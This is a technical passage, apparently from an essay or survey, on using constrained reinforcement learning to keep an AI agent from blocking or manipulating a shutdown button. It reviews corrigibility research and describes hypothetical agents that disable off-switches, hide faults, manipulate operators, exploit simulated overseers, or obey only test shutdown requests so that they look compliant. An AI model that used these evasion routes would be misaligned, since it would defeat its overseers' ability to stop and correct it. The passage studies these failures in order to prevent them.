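*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which damage in individual episodes differs widely from the average. An agent repeatedly chooses to go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or right, which brings neither and ends the episode. If the limit on expected damage is five, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The average damage is five, but a sixth of episodes have none and about 13% have more than ten. If the limit applies to every episode, the agent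 goes left five times and then right.

### A target that goes out of date

A fixed target causes trouble when people's reasons for pressing the button change. Suppose operators discover a fault, and the probability of a press under Leave rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Suppose also that the agent has no way to press the button itself. If the target stays at 0.3, the agent has to choose Prevent half the time:

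0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3

The constraint now requires the agent to obstruct people just when they have found a reason to stop it, even if the agent doesn't care whether the button is pressed. The reverse happens if conditions improve. If the probability under Leave falls to 0.1 and the agent can press the button, it must do so in a quarter of runs to bring the average back to 0.3.

Research on side effects has found another form of the same problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained agents with a penalty for changing the world relative to a baseline. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three kinds of penalty led the agent to take the sushi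 off the belt, because the customer eating it would change the world irreversibly, even though that change would have happened without the agent.

Computing the target from the baseline policy in the circumstances the agent actually faces solves this problem. After the fault, p₀ becomes 0.5 and the agent can meet the constraint by choosing Leave. This method requires estimating what would have happened under the baseline policy, because the target can no longer be read from a record of past presses. It also doesn't rule out the cancelling mixture, which still meets the constraint whenever the agent can push the probability both above and below the new target.

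### Charging for each shift

To stop shifts from cancelling, the designer can charge for the size of each one before taking the average. Let b be the baseline policy, and define the cost of taking action a in state s as:

d(s, a) = | P(press if the agent takes a and then follows b) − P(press if it follows b from s) |

With Leave as the baseline, Leave costs 0, Prevent costs 0.2 and Press costs 0.6. The mixture costs 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a budget of zero allows only Leave. After the fault, Leave still costs 0 and Prevent rises to 0.4. The designer takes the absolute value separately for each action, so the total is an ordinary expected cost and still linear in the occupancy measure. This total also limits the overall shift in press probability, because the difference between the agent's press probability and the baseline's is the expected sum of the signed shifts over a run, which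 cannot exceed the expected sum of their sizes.

A baseline that randomises between blocking and pressing would incur a cost, since each of its actions differs from its average action. A baseline that always takes the same action in a given state avoids this.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a penalty of the same form. At each step, it compares an action with doing nothing and adds up the absolute changes in how well the agent could pursue various other goals. In one gridworld, the agent is shut down after two steps, before it can reach its goal, unless it disables an off-switch. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and miss the goal, which it did when it had a perfect model of the environment. A version penalised only for losing abilities disabled the switch, because staying on increased its ability to pursue other goals. Krakovna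 and colleagues found the same difference between one-sided and absolute penalties when they compared the agent with one that had done nothing from the start.

The two groups got different results for penalties based on the starting state. Turner and colleagues found that their version protected the off-switch only when the penalty's weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues found that all such penalties protected it, perhaps because the researchers chose the best-performing weight for each penalty. Both groups used fixed weights rather than a learned multiplier.

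The words "and then follows b" in the definition of the cost matter because an agent charged for shifts in press probability could avoid the charge if the comparison assumed that it would block the button later anyway. Turner and colleagues describe a similar failure in an agent whose only goal besides its task is to stay on, for which it gets 1 per step. If the penalty compares disabling the off-switch now with waiting one step and then acting optimally, the agent can disable the switch one step later, so the options differ by one step of reward and the penalty is only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with actually being shut down would make the penalty 250 at a discount factor of 0.996. Their model-free agent failed the off-switch test for this reason.

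### What the baseline counts as a shift

Comparing the agent with a baseline that starts at the beginning of the run can make it undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase kept adding to the agent's penalty for differing from the baseline. Several versions of the agent collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt. A constraint on the total probability of a press has the same weakness. If the agent repairs a fault and operators become less likely to stop it, the constraint requires the agent to make a press more likely again.

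The penalty for each shift avoids this by comparing the agent with the baseline afresh at every decision. An agent that repairs the fault is penalized once and gains nothing by undoing the repair. But the agent is also penalized for undoing harm. A robot that leaves a crate in front of the button is penalized for blocking it, and again for moving the crate away, since that makes a press more likely than doing nothing would. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a similar problem, in which an agent opens a front door on its way to the shops and lets in wind that could knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, so it then has no reason to close the door.

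One proposed remedy is to let the agent undo changes but reward it for every step in which the task stays done, so that it earns more by leaving the vase off the belt. Lindner and colleagues point out that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown, because it earns reward for as long as it stays on.

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. Passengers would almost certainly reach for the emergency stop. Any competent driving would make intervention much less likely than it is under that baseline, so the constraint would penalise the agent for driving well. The baseline would have to be a competent driver, but Lindner and colleagues consider how to design safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

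The baseline also determines whether honesty counts as interference. Suppose an agent notices a fault that would lead its operators to stop it. If the baseline policy stays silent, a truthful report raises the probability of a press and counts as a shift. Hiding the fault is the shift if the baseline policy reports faults, because it lowers that probability. The constraint has the same mathematical form in both cases, so the designer has to decide in advance which ways of influencing people are acceptable and include them in the baseline.

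Even with a good baseline, ordinary work slightly changes the probability of intervention. For example, operators might be a little more likely to stop a noisy robot than a quiet one. Lindner and colleagues warn that when ordinary actions have many consequences, a strong penalty can stop an agent from acting at all and a weak one can fail to prevent real harm. A budget has the same problem, because a budget of zero might forbid useful work, while one large enough to allow that work also lets the agent deliberately change the probability by small amounts.

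### Averages, states, runs and imagined requests

A designer also has to decide where the constraint applies. Wachi and colleagues compare seven common forms, including limits on expected totals, limits at each time step and limits that must hold with certainty. For the button, the designer can compare these forms by checking which would allow the cancelling mixture.

A constraint in each state would stop the agent from blocking the button in one situation and making up for it in another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use such constraints in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* because an agent can keep its total cost under the limit while violating safety at particular moments. They argue that a single multiplier for all states tends to make the agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones, so they train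 a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. But this would not be enough for the button if the constraint still applied to an average, because the agent could choose at random between Prevent and Press in the same state and keep the probability there at 0.3.

Constraints on each run are stricter than constraints on the average. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) consider limits on the probability that a run exceeds its budget, on the average excess, and on the cost of every run. The agent's best action then depends on how much of the budget it has already used, so they add the accumulated cost to the state. Limiting presses in every run makes no sense, because a run contains either one press or none, and requiring none would require the agent to prevent them all. Limiting the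 absolute shift in every run works well. In variant B, an average budget of 0.02 lets the agent choose Prevent in one run out of ten, but if the same limit applies to every run, the agent can never choose Prevent.

The last form concerns a request set from outside, as in causal indifference. Carey and Everitt require the agent to shut down with probability 1 if a request is set this way. This requirement covers requests the agent would normally have prevented, but does not restrict the agent from preventing them.

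| What the constraint limits | Requirement in the button example, variant B | Is the cancelling mixture allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | Press probability of 0.3 | Yes |
| Average in each state | Press probability of 0.3 whenever the agent faces the choice | Yes |
| Average absolute shift | At most 0.02 | No, but the agent may choose Prevent 10% of the time |
| Absolute shift in every run | At most 0.02 | No, only Leave |
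| Response to a request set from outside | The agent shuts down | Yes, if the agent obeys |

### Putting the ability to shut down first

Two earlier works write conditions about shutdown as constraints, though neither reports an experiment. In *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation*, Åslund and Carey (2019) first assume that the agent cannot affect the button. The agent acts once, the operator may then press the button, and the agent sees whether it was pressed. By then, the agent's first action may have left it unable to shut down, for example by using up the resources it needed to do so.

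Causal indifference deals with this by maximising a weighted sum of task utility and shutdown utility. Åslund and Carey argue that if the utilities are unbounded, no weighted sum can guarantee that the agent stays able to shut down. Suppose the agent that writes software for heavy machinery gives up 1 unit of task utility to save 1,000 units of shutdown utility. If a mistake in the task utility raises the 1 unit to 5,000, the agent writes software that ignores the button. Multiplying the weight on shutdown by ten would fix that case, but not one where the mistake raises it to 50,000. Åslund and Carey claim only that a designer cannot rule out an action whose task utility outweighs the shutdown utility, not that one always exists.

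One proposal is to use a constraint instead. The agent first discards every action whose expected shutdown utility falls below a threshold, then picks the remaining action with the highest task utility. A mistake in the task utility cannot bring back a discarded action, however large the mistake is. But the agent may do its task very badly if almost every useful action makes shutdown harder. Bounding the task utility also works. If it always lies between 0 and 1 and the probability of a successful shutdown has a weight of 100, no gain on the task can justify lowering that probability by more than one percentage point. Nayebi protects access to the off-switch with a separate utility term.

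The argument against weighted sums is relevant to learned multipliers, because a multiplier is also a weight. It rises during training until the agent meets the constraint, so it can offset a task utility that is too large in the training environment. If the multiplier then stays fixed, a more valuable opportunity after training could outweigh it. A hard threshold avoids this weakness if the agent can still tell which actions fall below it.

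### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt deal with influence over people as well. They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down with probability 1 if a request is set from outside.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue has lower expected utility for them than shutting it down.
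- Caution: shutting the agent down would give the human an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

Caution closes a loophole. Without it, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never want to shut it down.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Their proof splits the situations the human might observe into two groups. Where shutdown looks better than continuing, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the utility of shutdown. In all other situations, continuing is by definition at least as good as shutdown. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

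Suppose a shutdown is always worth 0 to the operator. In 30% of cases the operator sees signs that continuing would be worth −5, and in the rest it would be worth 2. An agent that always continued would average −0.1. If the operator is vigilant and the agent obeys, the average is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet all three conditions. If at least one policy meets them, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable policy. This guarantee comes from the constraints, so it holds for any reward function, even a mistaken one.

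None of these constraints fixes the probability of a request. An agent that warns its operator about a fault makes a request more likely, which vigilance allows and may require. Conversely, an agent can exactly match the press probability of a silent baseline while its operator remains unaware of the danger. Vigilance still allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human has no reason to stop this agent as long as the combined result is good for them.

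The main difficulty, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge, is that vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for shutdown requests. Corrigibility is supposed to protect people when the designer has got the utility function wrong, so Carey and Everitt do not consider an algorithm that needs the correct one satisfactory. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan so that the human understands it, or using a penalty like Turner and colleagues' to keep the agent's effects small. These may fall short, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1. The no-shift condition needs only a baseline and an estimate of how likely people are to intervene, not a utility function, but it does not guarantee that the human benefits.

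Obedience does not depend on the human's utility function either, and a designer can test it by sending requests during training. For a simple robot, shutting down can just mean cutting the power. Carey and Everitt note that shutdown is harder to define for a system that controls an electricity network, where a sudden stop could be dangerous, or for one that has delegated its work to other agents that keep running.

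## Measuring whether the policy has moved the probability

A learned multiplier is updated using only the violation measured during training, so an error in the measured probability of a press leads to an error in the multiplier. The no-shift condition is especially hard to measure because it compares two policies, and the difference between them may be small.

### Counting presses under two policies

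The direct method is to run the current policy and the baseline policy for a number of episodes each, record the share of episodes in which someone presses the button, and subtract the baseline's share from the current policy's. Suppose people press the button in 44 of 200 episodes with the current policy and in 60 of 200 with the baseline. The measured shift is 0.22 − 0.30 = −0.08. With a tolerance of 0.02, the current policy violates the floor by 0.06, so the multiplier on the floor rises by 0.06 times the step size. The policy is well below the ceiling, so the multiplier on the ceiling falls or stays at zero.

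The two sets of episodes have to take place under the same conditions. If the baseline runs at night, when tired operators press less, an agent that prevents presses during the day can look compliant. Randomly assigning each episode to one of the policies solves this problem. A designer can also measure a fixed baseline once, or use a model that predicts how often people would have pressed. If that prediction is too low, an agent that prevents presses looks more compliant than it is, and an agent that leaves the button alone seems to cause presses.

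Penalizing the agent for the size of each shift in the press probability requires a comparison at every decision. In a simulator, the training process can copy the current state, take the agent's action in one copy and the baseline's in the other, and then follow the baseline in both. Taking the absolute difference between the two measured press rates makes the agent look less compliant than it is, because random errors in either direction count as shifts. If an action has no effect on a press probability of 0.3, and each copy runs 100 times, the two measured rates will still differ by about 0.05 on average. Using the same random draws in both copies reduces this error.

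### How many episodes a small shift requires

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an exact expected cost would take infinitely many runs, so in practice researchers average a finite number. The standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of episodes needed under each policy:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance and 80% power. With these, the test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no shift, and detects a real shift of the stated size 80% of the time.

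| Press rate under the baseline | Press rate under the agent | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | about 60 |
| 30% | 28% | about 8,100 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | about 163,000 |

A designer therefore needs fairly few episodes to catch an agent that always chooses Prevent, but thousands to check a tolerance of 0.02. A test with too few episodes will miss most shifts, so almost any agent will look compliant. To show that an agent complies, the designer needs enough data to rule out shifts larger than the tolerance.

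Training algorithms usually update the multiplier after far fewer episodes. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses batches of 20,000 time steps for its standard Lagrangian method, and *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses 30,000. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, these batches contain 20 and 30 episodes. With 20 episodes, 82% of batches contain no press when the true rate is 1%, and 74% contain none when it is 1.5%. A batch with one press gives a measured rate of 5%.

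No single update has to be statistically significant, because the multiplier adds up violations over many updates and random errors tend to cancel. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, update the multiplier after a single run. Applied to a ceiling of 1% on presses, their rule would lower the multiplier by 0.01 times the step size after a run without a press and raise it by 0.99 times the step size after a run with one. These changes cancel on average if people press in exactly 1% of runs. But at 20 episodes per update, 7,700 episodes take almost 390 updates. The policy changes during that time, so the accumulated data come from a mixture of old policies, and the noise can make the multiplier swing.

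Rare events make the rate even harder to measure. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the variance of a measured yes-or-no rate, divided by the square of the rate, grows in proportion to 1/(pN), where p is the true rate and N is the number of runs. In the paper's tests on three simulated tasks, an agent was allowed to exceed its cost limit in at most 2% of runs. Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy, settled at 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% when given a yes-or-no cost. Only two of its 90 training runs met the 2% requirement.

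Their own method, which estimates the risk from the mean and variance of a graded cost, met it in 82 of 90. The method would help much less with a button, because a button is either pressed or not, and nearly every run would still have a cost of zero. It is also conservative by design, and in one set of tests the rate settled at between a quarter and a half of the limit. Staying that far below the limit is good when the rate is of accidents, but an agent that halves the rate of human intervention violates the no-shift condition.

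### Learned predictors of future presses

Counting button presses over whole episodes doesn't show which actions affected the presses. Many algorithms therefore train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost from the current state and action. Here, the critic would predict the probability that someone presses the button later in the episode.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains why these predictions tend to be too low. An agent that has exceeded its budget looks for actions with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by mistake. Suppose two actions each lead to a press with probability 0.3, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.2 three times out of four, so it averages 0.25. The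 critic also learns from its own predictions about later states, which spreads the error. Gao and colleagues compared the critics' predictions in two algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 episodes, and the critics consistently underestimated it.

This bias makes an agent look more compliant than it is with a ceiling on the probability of a press, and the reverse bias does the same for a floor. An agent that has prevented too many presses searches for actions with a high predicted probability of a press, and some of those predictions are high only by mistake.

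*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why such errors matter more for costs than for rewards. A reward critic works well as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but an error in the predicted level of cost can make an unsafe policy appear to meet its limit. The paper proposes training several cost critics and using their average prediction plus a margin that grows with their disagreement. The method of Gao and colleagues likewise raises the predicted cost near states that turned out to be unsafe. Raising the prediction is cautious for a ceiling but would loosen a floor, so the designer should subtract the margin when checking a floor. If the critics predict an average press probability of 0.29 with a margin of 0.02, a cautious designer would use 0.31 to check the ceiling and 0.27 to check the floor.

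The harm a biased critic does depends on the data used to update the multiplier. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses both common methods. One updates the multiplier from the average cost of finished episodes, so real presses can correct it even when the critic is wrong. The other uses the critic's prediction at the start of an episode, so the critic's bias directly changes the multiplier. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that Lagrangian methods that learn from data collected by earlier policies often violate their constraints because they underestimate cost.

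Measuring real costs does not always correct the agent's behaviour. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with a cost budget of zero, a safe action that earns no reward, and an unsafe action that earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The agent learns from a model whose data never included the unsafe event, so the model predicts no cost for either action. Real episodes reveal the violation, so the multiplier keeps rising, but the predicted penalty is still the multiplier times zero and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

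A related problem arises when the only data are records of people stopping an agent. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) simulated such records for highway driving, using an automatic monitor that ended each run when the car came too close to another vehicle. A critic trained on these stops predicted almost no cost even when the car was dangerously close. They then trained a second network to predict from the run so far whether it would end in a stop, and set each step's cost to the change in that prediction. This kept the total cost of each run, and therefore the constraint, the same, but violations on the highway and in a robot-arm task fell roughly fivefold.

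The method finds situations that tend to come before a stop, but these may not have caused it. If operators press the button more often in bad weather, an agent working in a storm will look less compliant even if it has done nothing to influence the operators. Jiang and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the state, which gives early warning without a prediction when a cost builds up gradually, as battery use does. This gives no warning of a button press, because the recorded cost stays at zero until the press happens.

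### From a measured probability to a better policy

To meet the constraint, the training process also has to know how a small change to the policy would change the probability of a press. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for this gradient. Applied to the button, it is:

gradient of P(no press) = average over runs of [G × sum over steps of ∇ log π(a | s)]

G is 1 if nobody presses the button during the run and 0 if somebody does. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. Each run without a press therefore makes its actions more likely, and a run with a press has no effect. The gradient of the probability of a press has the opposite sign. The formula doesn't require a model of how people react, because the recorded outcomes already reflect their reactions.

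The estimate is correct on average, so it doesn't systematically make the agent look more or less compliant, but it is noisy because it treats every action in a run alike. Chen and colleagues also give a version in which a critic predicts, after each action, the probability of completing the rest of the run without a violation. This reduces the noise and lets the policy learn from the early part of a run that later goes wrong, but any bias in the critic also biases the gradient.

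### Using data from another policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from runs collected under another. The usual method, importance sampling, divides the probability of each recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the old one. It then multiplies these ratios across all the steps of a run to get that run's weight. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that the resulting estimate is correct on average, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each recorded action, a run of 50 steps gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A few such runs can dominate the estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) observes that keeping the weights manageable restricts the method to policies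 very close to the one that collected the data.

Estimates of the press probability from baseline runs can also be wrong because the baseline may never take some of the agent's actions. Suppose the baseline always chooses Leave, while the agent chooses Prevent 75% of the time and Leave 25%. If the button is pressed with probability 0.1 after Prevent and 0.3 after Leave, the agent's true press probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. Every baseline run gets a weight of 0.25, so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the agent looks less compliant than it is. A common variant divides by the total weight to reduce the variance. It gives 0.3, the same as the baseline, so the agent looks perfectly compliant. Neither estimate accounts for the effect of Prevent, because the data contain no runs in which it was chosen.

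Importance sampling can also help estimate the probability of very rare events if the designer samples from a policy that produces them more often. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered language models' weights to make chosen outputs more frequent, then corrected for the change. In their most easily checked tests, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below one in ten million. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these events fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

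That helps determine whether an agent threatens its operators once in a million runs or once in a billion, but telling 1.5% from 1% requires far more precision. If the altered model rarely produces some forms of the event, the estimate will usually be too low. An agent with several ways of manipulating its operators would then look more compliant than it is.

### Pressing the button at random

Testing a constraint on how the agent would respond to a request imposed from outside takes data other than records of natural requests. Suppose operators ask the agent to shut down only when it is idle, and it always obeys. Its record is perfect, even if it would ignore a request in the middle of a task. Records of natural requests also omit every situation in which the agent prevented people from asking.

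The training process can solve this by pressing the button itself, in a random tenth of episodes and at a random step. Because the presses are random, the results show how the agent responds across all the situations it encounters. Forced presses also provide more data. At a natural request rate of 1%, 7,700 episodes contain about 77 natural requests and 770 forced ones. If an agent obeys all of 300 forced requests, the designer can be about 95% confident that it would disobey fewer than 1% of such requests. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition requires a failure rate of zero, which no finite number of tests can establish.

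If the agent can tell a forced press from a real one, it may obey only the forced ones and look more compliant than it is. The designer should also leave episodes with forced presses out when measuring the no-shift condition, because including them makes the agent look more compliant. With forced presses in a tenth of episodes, the measured shift from choosing Prevent falls from 0.20 to 0.18.

### Simulated overseers

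Testing for the shift from 1% to 1.5% takes about 15,500 episodes across the two policies. If a person supervises each episode for ten minutes, one comparison takes about 2,600 hours. Designers will therefore be tempted to have a language model play the operator, but the agent will then meet the constraint only with a simulated operator.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how closely simulated users resemble people. They had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, including GPT-5.1. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgements, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead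 of objecting. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real and simulated users in coding and writing tasks, across 24 simulators.

Neither study involved a shutdown button, but simulated operators who rarely object would probably press one too rarely. Suppose they press a fifth as often as real operators, with probability 0.06 under Leave and 0.02 under Prevent. The real shift of 0.20 then appears as 0.04 in simulation, and a tolerance of 0.05 would let the agent choose Prevent every time. Simulated operators who are easier to influence than real ones would instead make the agent look less compliant than it is.

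Training can widen the gap. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit a simulator's quirks, such as its tendency to agree with the agent's mistakes, and learn to win its approval instead of doing the task well. If the constraint sets a floor on the probability of a press, the agent could exploit a quirk that makes the simulator press the button. Suppose the agent blocks the button for most of a long task, which lowers the press probability to 0.1, then unblocks it and makes an odd apology at the last step. If the apology makes the simulated operator press in two-ninths of the remaining runs, the total returns to 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. The agent meets the constraint and loses almost no reward, because the extra presses come when the work is nearly finished. Real operators ignore the apology, so their press probability stays at 0.1.

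One response is to train the simulator to behave more like real users, as *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* proposes. The designer should still test the finished policy with real people, which is practical for a shift as large as this one, but detecting a small shift would take far more testing.

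## What the multiplier does to the agent's incentive

During training, the measured violation sets the multiplier, and the multiplier changes the agent's reward. In the button example the Lagrangian is:

L = return − λ (press probability − 0.3)

The no-shift condition holds the probability at a set value, so λ can be positive or negative. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that this is because moving an equality constraint can raise or lower the best achievable value, depending on the direction. A negative λ adds reward for a button press. At λ = −10, the agent gains 10 whenever somebody presses the button and loses a fixed 3, which is the same for every action and so doesn't affect its choice.

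### Choosing the price before the policy

The original problem fixes the policy first and then lets λ take the value that makes L smallest, which rules out any policy that misses the target. The dual problem reverses the order. It fixes λ first and asks how well the agent can do at that price:

d(λ) = the largest L that any policy reaches at λ

In variant A, where an unpressed run returns 10, the dual function d(λ) is the largest of three numbers: 7 for Leave, 9 + 0.2λ for Prevent and 1 − 0.6λ for Press. With no reward for a press (λ = 0), Prevent scores highest, at 9. With a reward of 5 (λ = −5), Prevent is still highest, at 8. At a reward of 10 (λ = −10) all three actions score 7, and at 15 (λ = −15) Press is highest, at 10. The lowest value of d is 7, which is also the best return the agent can get while keeping the probability of a press at 0.3.

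The dual function d can never fall below the constrained optimum, because a policy that meets the constraint has no violation to penalize, so its L equals its return at every multiplier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states this property, weak duality, for constrained problems in general. Strong duality is the further property that the lowest value of d equals the constrained optimum. It lets a designer search for the right multiplier and use ordinary reinforcement learning for the rest. Without strong duality, d is higher than the best return the agent can earn within the constraint, whatever the multiplier.

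The optimal multiplier is also a shadow price, the rate at which the best return changes as the constraint moves. Lowering the target in variant A from 0.3 to 0.28 raises the best return from 7 to 7.2, which is 10 per unit of probability. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains a system to search knowledge graphs within budgets for time and text, interprets its multipliers this way, as the accuracy that one more step or token would add. For a shutdown button, a designer can use the multiplier to estimate how much the agent would gain from a small shift in the press probability, even if they never deploy the constrained policy.

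### Why there is no duality gap

Expected return is not concave in the policy, but proofs of strong duality usually need a concave objective. If return were concave, a policy halfway between two others would earn at least the average of their returns. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it turns left at two junctions in a row and 0 otherwise. A policy that always turns left earns 1, and one that always turns right earns 0. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that turns left with probability 0.5 at each junction. Its expected return is 0.25, which is less than the average of 0.5.

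Averaging the occupancy measures works better. Half of the runs go left twice and half turn right at once, so the agent turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second, which earns 0.5. Return and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the constrained problem is a linear programme, a result that Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) credit to Altman's 1999 book. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that under suitable conditions there is no duality gap even with countably infinitely many states.

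Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved the same for continuous states and actions in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). Their proof treats the best return as a function of the target. For any two targets, an equal mixture of the best policies' occupancy measures meets the average target and earns the average of the two returns, so the best return at the average target is at least that high. The best return is therefore concave in the target, even though return is not concave in the policy, and strong duality follows from a standard theorem.

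Variant B, where Prevent earns an extra 1 for keeping out dust, shows how much this depends on randomising. If the agent had to choose a single action, only Leave would meet the target, and it returns 7. The lowest value of d is 7.75, so there would be a gap of 0.75. The cancelling mixture of Prevent and Press returns 7.75, which closes the gap.

The theorem also requires a strictly feasible policy, one that satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi et al., 2024) measures this margin as the largest amount by which one policy can satisfy all the constraints at once. An exact target leaves no margin. With a floor and a ceiling, the margin equals the tolerance, and the baseline policy achieves it because its shift is zero. Any positive tolerance is therefore enough,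 as long as the agent can imitate the baseline.

A small finite problem like the button example has no gap even without this margin, but the margin also limits the multiplier. Suppose the agent in variant B can only choose Leave or Prevent, and the target is exactly 0.3. If the multiplier adds 15 reward per press, both actions are worth 7, and any larger multiplier also keeps the agent at Leave. Every accidental choice of Prevent raises the multiplier further, and nothing lowers it. With a tolerance of 0.02, the agent's optimum is to choose Prevent in a tenth of runs, which earns 7.3. The baseline's score, 7 plus 0.02 times the multiplier, cannot exceed that optimum, so the multiplier is at most 0.3 / 0.02 = 15.

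Neural networks can represent most policies only approximately. Paternain and colleagues proved that the resulting duality gap is at most proportional to the approximation error, with a factor that grows with the multiplier. They tested the theory on a grid where the shortest route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. Like the no-shift condition, this requirement constrains the probability of an event. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best route exactly for each multiplier value, and shrank more slowly when they took one step of policy improvement per value. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases, but very coarse policies, which had to treat whole groups of squares alike, failed to learn the task. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that many networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and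 sometimes its variance. Such a network could struggle to represent a choice between two very different actions, which the optimum in variant B requires.

Strong duality may fail when the designer is uncertain about people's behaviour. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, proved that a duality gap can exist when a policy must satisfy its constraints in the worst case over a range of transition probabilities. Their counterexample has two states and one action with an uncertain outcome. A designer who doesn't know how readily operators press the button, and wants the no-shift condition to hold for every plausible operator, may face this kind of problem. Ma and colleagues note that primal-dual training could still converge to a good policy despite a gap, but strong duality no longer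 guarantees it.

### A payment for each press

The optimal multiplier is −10 in variant A and −11.25 in variant B. The table compares the scores at these multipliers with those of an agent that receives the compensatory reward.

| Action | Variant A, L at λ = −10 | Variant B, L at λ = −11.25 | Variant B, return plus compensatory reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Prevent | 7 | 7.75 | 11 |
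| Press | 7 | 7.75 | 10 |

In variant A, the multiplier pays the agent 10 for each press, exactly the compensatory reward that Soares and colleagues' formula gives. Training can find this payment by counting presses, without anyone working out what a press costs the agent. (If an unpressed run returned −10, the multiplier would be +10, a charge that removes the agent's reason to press the button.)

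But an agent that scores 7 whatever it does has no reason to choose Leave. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every optimal constrained policy maximises L at the optimal multiplier, and note that other policies may too. In variant A every policy maximises it, including one that always blocks the button. The optimal multiplier therefore meets the no-incentive condition but does not guarantee the no-shift condition. The same is true of the compensatory reward.

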